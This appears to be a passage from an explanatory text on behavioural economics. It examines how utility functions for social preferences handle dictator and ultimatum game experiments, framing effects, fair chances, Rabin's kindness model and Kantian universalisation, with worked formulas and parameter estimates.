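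The four-part function can respond to the new option, but in the wrong direction. It divides payoffs by the largest possible payoff, which rises from $10 to $15 when the dictator can take $5. Someone with an altruism target of 0.6 and no other values wants the recipient to have $6 without the taking option and $9 with it, so their gift rises from $1 to $4. If the modeller divides by $15 in both cases, the gift does not change.

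### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students, the dictators, to divide $10 with another student. Before the recipients heard about the game, each dictator was then offered $9 to leave. The recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. Eleven dictators accepted, including nine who had planned to give something.

If only payoffs mattered, a selfish dictator would do better to keep all $10 than to leave with $9, and one who cares about the recipient would do better to keep $9 and give $1. A second study rules out explaining the choice with a function that ranks $9 for the dictator and $0 for the recipient first. In a private version of the game, the experimenters added any gift to the recipient's pay for another task, so the recipient never knew where it came from. The possible payoffs were the same, yet only one dictator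 paid to leave.

Dana and colleagues conclude that many dictators give because they think the recipient expects it. A simple formula for this motive is

utility = own payoff − g × max(0, expected gift − actual gift)

A dictator who thinks the recipient expects $5 gives the $5 if g = 1.5, for a utility of 5, and keeps everything if g = 0.5, for a utility of 7.5. In both cases the dictator prefers to leave with $9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. This fits the finding that leaving depended little on the size of the planned gift. But the formula also implies that everyone who planned to give more than $1 should leave, and 18 of the 27 planned givers stayed. Many of them probably cared about the recipient as well.

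Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could receive the full amount without playing the dictator game. Some people who gave money when they had to play chose to avoid the game when they could, which left the recipient with less. They could also have kept the full amount by playing and giving nothing.

People may also choose differently between the same payoffs when getting one of them requires a lie. In an experiment by Gneezy, one player knew how much each of two options would pay and told a second player which one would pay the second player more. The second player then picked an option. Many people told the truth even when a lie would have earned them more, and they chose differently when they could pick between the same payoffs without lying.

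### What else the proposer could have offered

A responder who is offered £2 out of £10 in the ultimatum game always faces the same payoffs, but the proposer's only other possible offer might be £5 in one game and nothing in another. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that how often responders refused the same offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Falk and Fischbacher write in *A theory of reciprocity* that refusals were more common when the proposer could have made a friendlier offer.

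A function with envy and guilt terms cannot produce this difference, but Levine's function can, because a proposer who turns down an equal split reveals more spite than one who had nothing better to offer.

Falk and Fischbacher also describe an experiment in which chance sometimes determined the first player's move. When it did, people rewarded and punished the first player significantly less, but most still responded to some extent. A model that included intentions but no concern for outcomes would therefore also be wrong.

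### Changing the words

Experimenters can also rename the options without otherwise changing them. Capraro and colleagues review several examples. Responders in the ultimatum game are more likely to turn down an offer when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal division with a larger total. More people choose the larger total when it is labelled "more generous", and more choose the equal division when it is labelled "more fair".

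The trade-off game resembles the games that Engelmann and Strobel, and later Fehr and colleagues, used to compare concern for equality with concern for the total payoff. The proportions they found may therefore depend on their instructions as well as their participants.

Some wording effects are less of a problem for payoff functions. People cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". The name might change what players expect each other to do, and a conditional cooperator with fixed preferences would respond to that. Responders and people in the trade-off game don't have to guess what others will do, so their choices are better tests of payoff functions.

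Some changes of description do not reliably affect giving. In one version of the dictator game, the money starts with the recipient, or with both players, and the dictator decides how much to take. Two studies found that this made dictators more generous, and one of them traced the effect to what people considered socially appropriate. Four other studies found no such effect. Capraro and colleagues nevertheless report general agreement that instructions can change giving when their wording raises moral concerns.

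### Fair chances

Chance creates a separate difficulty. A mother with two children and one sweet that she can't divide may prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. Under expected utility, the coin toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, so it can't be better than both. If she cares equally about the children, she should not mind whether she tosses a coin or chooses a child. A mother who strictly prefers the coin toss cares about the children's chances as well as about who gets the sweet.

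A modeller could represent this by applying the utility function to expected payoffs as well as final ones. For example, the mother's utility could be 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the children's payoffs. The coefficient is 0.5 whichever child gets the sweet, so her utility is 0.5. Before the toss, each child expects half a sweet, so the coefficient is 0 and her utility is 1. If she gives final payoffs a weight of 0.7 and expected payoffs a weight of 0.3, the toss is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. She therefore prefers it to giving the sweet directly to either child, which is worth 0.5.

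Once the coin has landed, however, one child is certain to get the sweet and the other to get nothing. Under the same formula, she would now prefer to toss again. To avoid this prediction, the modeller has to make her utility depend on whether she has already tossed a coin, which is not part of anybody's payoff.

Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, examine when a preference for equal expected payoffs is compatible with expected utility. They take Alice's social preference to be the difference between her utility in a game with Bob and her utility when she faces the same gamble alone. In their example, Bob's expected payoff is 10 whatever Alice does. Hers is 5 from one action, 15 from another, and 10 if she tosses a coin to choose between them. She loses 1 unit of utility when their expected payoffs are unequal.

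The two actions are therefore worth 4 and 14 to her, and under expected utility the coin toss must be worth their average, 9. But the toss gives both players the same expected payoff, so she has no social loss, and the toss must also be worth 9 to her when she is alone, even though her expected payoff is 10. Alice would have to dislike randomness for its own sake exactly as much as she likes it for fairness. If she follows expected utility both alone and with Bob, she cannot have this preference for equal chances.

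### Responding to kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, brings intentions into utility by comparing what a player gives with what that player could have given:

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

These are all payoffs to the other player. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest that the giver could choose, leaving out options that make one player worse off without helping the other. For example, if a proposer expects the responder to accept, an offer of £2 has a kindness of −0.5 when the alternative is £5, +0.5 when the alternative is £0, and 0 when there is no alternative.

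A player's utility is then

U = own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

When the other player is kind, being kind in return raises utility. When the other player is unkind, being unkind does.

In Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 4X each and two defectors get X each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6X and the cooperator nothing. The formula gives these utilities:

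| What the other player does | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and expects cooperation | 4X + 0.75 | 6X + 0.25 |
| Defects and expects defection | −0.75 | X − 0.25 |

If X is below 0.25, a player cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. A fixed positive weight on the other's payoff could not produce this pattern, because someone willing to give up 2X so that a cooperator gains 4X would also give up X so that a defector gains 5X. If the rules force the other player to cooperate, that player's kindness is 0, so the first player defects.

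This requires the modeller to specify what players believe about each other's beliefs. Rabin shows why with an example in which a man and a woman choose between opera and boxing and get nothing if they go to different events. If he thinks she is going to boxing because she expects to meet him there, he goes too. If he thinks she is going to boxing while expecting him at the opera, she seems willing to give up her own payoff to hurt him, and when the stakes are small he retaliates by going to the opera. Her action is the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on their actions cannot make him strictly prefer boxing in one case and opera in the other.

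Rabin's model covers only games between two people. Extending it pair by pair to the 200 agents in Jäger's segregation model would require each agent to hold two beliefs about each of the 199 others, one about what the other will do and one about what the other expects. The total would be almost 80,000 beliefs.

The model's predictions also depend on the scale of payoffs. When X is 20p, mutual cooperation is possible if payoffs are measured in pounds, but not if they are measured in pence, so someone has to estimate how much money a unit of kindness is worth. The model can't explain gifts in the dictator game either. It predicts that the dictator keeps everything, because the recipient has no choices and so can't be kind.

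### Utility from descriptions

Capraro and colleagues argue that economists should let utility depend on the language that describes each action. One could, for instance, add a moral rating of the words to a payoff function. A responder with an envy of 0.5 who accepts £2 out of £10 has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If refusing is described as "rejecting the offer", with a rating of 0, it has a utility of 0 and the responder refuses. If it is described as "reducing the proposer's payoff", with a rating of −1.5, it has a utility of −1.5 and the responder accepts.

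This function could fit any pattern of choices if the ratings were chosen freely, so they have to come from an independent source, such as the raters that researchers use for norm-based utility. Capraro and colleagues suggest using sentiment analysis, in which computers estimate how positive or negative a text is.

The approach suits experiments because participants read instructions. A simulated driver or household has no instructions to read, so the modeller would have to decide how each agent describes its options. Language also does not obviously explain why dictators stopped paying to leave when their gifts were anonymous.

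### If everyone did the same

Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, propose that people partly judge an action by what would happen if others did the same, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant. Economists call this universalisation. Writing π(x, y) for a person's payoff from doing x when the other person does y, the utility function is

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The parameter κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality. In larger groups, a person in effect imagines that a share κ of the others would copy them. Alger and Weibull prove that, in their model, natural selection favours these preferences when people tend to interact with others of their own type.

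In the standard public goods game, universalisation leads to the same choices as linear altruism. Each unit a player gives costs them 1 − α, where α is again the marginal return. The player imagines that κ(n − 1) others would also give a unit, each of which would return α. Giving is therefore worthwhile if κ is above (1 − α) / ((n − 1)α), which is also the threshold for the weight w in the linear sum. The threshold does not depend on what the others actually give, so universalisation cannot explain conditional cooperators either.

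The two motives come apart when people have to coordinate. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two people get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. If everybody else chooses B, an altruist does too, because choosing A would leave both people with nothing. Someone with κ above one half chooses A, since that would be best if everyone did it. (Alger and Weibull put the threshold at one third, but their formula implies one half.)

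Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, shows that no ranking of final payoffs can represent this motive. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other chooses right. Otherwise both get nothing. Left is the only action that gives both players 1 when both choose it, so a player with κ above one third chooses left under either of two beliefs about what the other will do.

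If that player thinks the other is equally likely to go left or to the middle, going left gives an even chance that both players get 1, while going to the middle gives them nothing. If the other is equally likely to go to the middle or right, going left gives them nothing, while going to the middle or right gives an even chance that both get 1. The player thus prefers the even chance to nothing in one case but has the opposite preference in the other.

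To use the formula, a modeller must decide which actions count as the same. When two cars are heading straight at each other on an east-west road, the drivers are safe if each swerves to their own left, but they collide if both swerve north. For the driver heading east, "left" and "north" are the same movement. Salonia suggests comparing what people sacrifice instead of the names of their actions, so that two changes count as equivalent if they set each person's aims back equally.

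Universalisation also does little to explain the earlier experiments. If everybody kept $10 and left $5 for the recipient, the result would be the same whether or not taking $1 had been an option.

### Universalisation in the ultimatum game

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine universalisation with envy α and guilt β in a formula for two people:

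U = (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × shortfall − β × lead + κ × own payoff if both used the same strategy

A proposer and a responder make different choices, so "the same strategy" needs a definition. In this model, a strategy consists of the offer a player would make as proposer and the smallest offer they would accept as responder. Each player chooses both before learning their role.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated the parameters from an earlier experiment at Tilburg University in which people, mostly students, played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and small ultimatum games. They sorted 96 participants into three types and predicted how each type would play the standard dictator and ultimatum games. The names in the table are descriptive labels for the estimates.

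| | Generous | Neutral | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| Envy α | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Guilt β | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Morality κ | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Predicted gift as dictator | 38% | 10% | 0% |
| Smallest offer accepted | 1% | 0% | 3% |

All three types have some concern for universalisation, and they differ mainly in envy and guilt. A negative β means the spiteful type enjoys being ahead. The estimates suggest that both generous and spiteful people refuse low offers, as another experiment had found. But the evidence that generous people do so is weak, because the envy estimate for that type has a standard error of 0.08 and could easily be zero.

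In the model, people refuse positive offers only if they have some envy, however moral they are. Morality can strengthen the effect of envy because the factor 1 − κ reduces the weight on their own money. If the value of money is linear and a person's own offer is at least as high as the smallest offer they accept, that smallest share is

α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With κ = 0, this is the formula from Fehr and Schmidt's model. For the spiteful type, including morality raises the share from 18% to 20%.

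The table shows only 3% for that type because Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe assumed that the value of money grows with its logarithm, which makes the first few cents very valuable and hard to refuse. Assuming a linear value would also change the parameter estimates. They treat their predictions as qualitative, and another experiment found an average smallest acceptable offer of about 33%. Their function leaves out reciprocity, so it cannot explain why the same offer is less acceptable when the proposer could have made a better one.

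### When payoffs are enough

Adding all these motives to a single function would require beliefs, moral ratings, definitions of equivalent actions and more parameters than a modeller could estimate from most data. The modeller can avoid much of this if only the amounts at stake vary from one situation to the next. The agents must still have the same kinds of options, know the same things about each other, describe their options in the same way and reach outcomes by the same mix of choice and chance.

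Andreoni and Miller's dictator experiment came close to this, because little changed between tasks except the number of tokens and the price of giving. Nearly all the students in it chose consistently. Some changes of context also have little effect. Among the Danish adults, earning the money first made little difference to gifts as long as the options stayed the same.

The estimated parameters still depend on the context in which they were estimated. If we fit Zoë's formula to the average Danish dictator who had not worked, the weight on the dictator's own money is 0.57 when dictators can only give and 0.74 when they can also take. Part of this gap comes from dictators who would have taken money in the first case if they could, but fewer dictators gave when taking was allowed, which suggests that the options also changed what people were willing to do.

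A payoff function is therefore least reliable for predicting the effects of a policy that creates new options or changes who knows what. For example, a model might fit door-to-door donations well when collectors arrive unannounced. If the charity starts announcing its visits, some of those donors may pretend to be out, and a function fitted only to amounts of money cannot predict how many.
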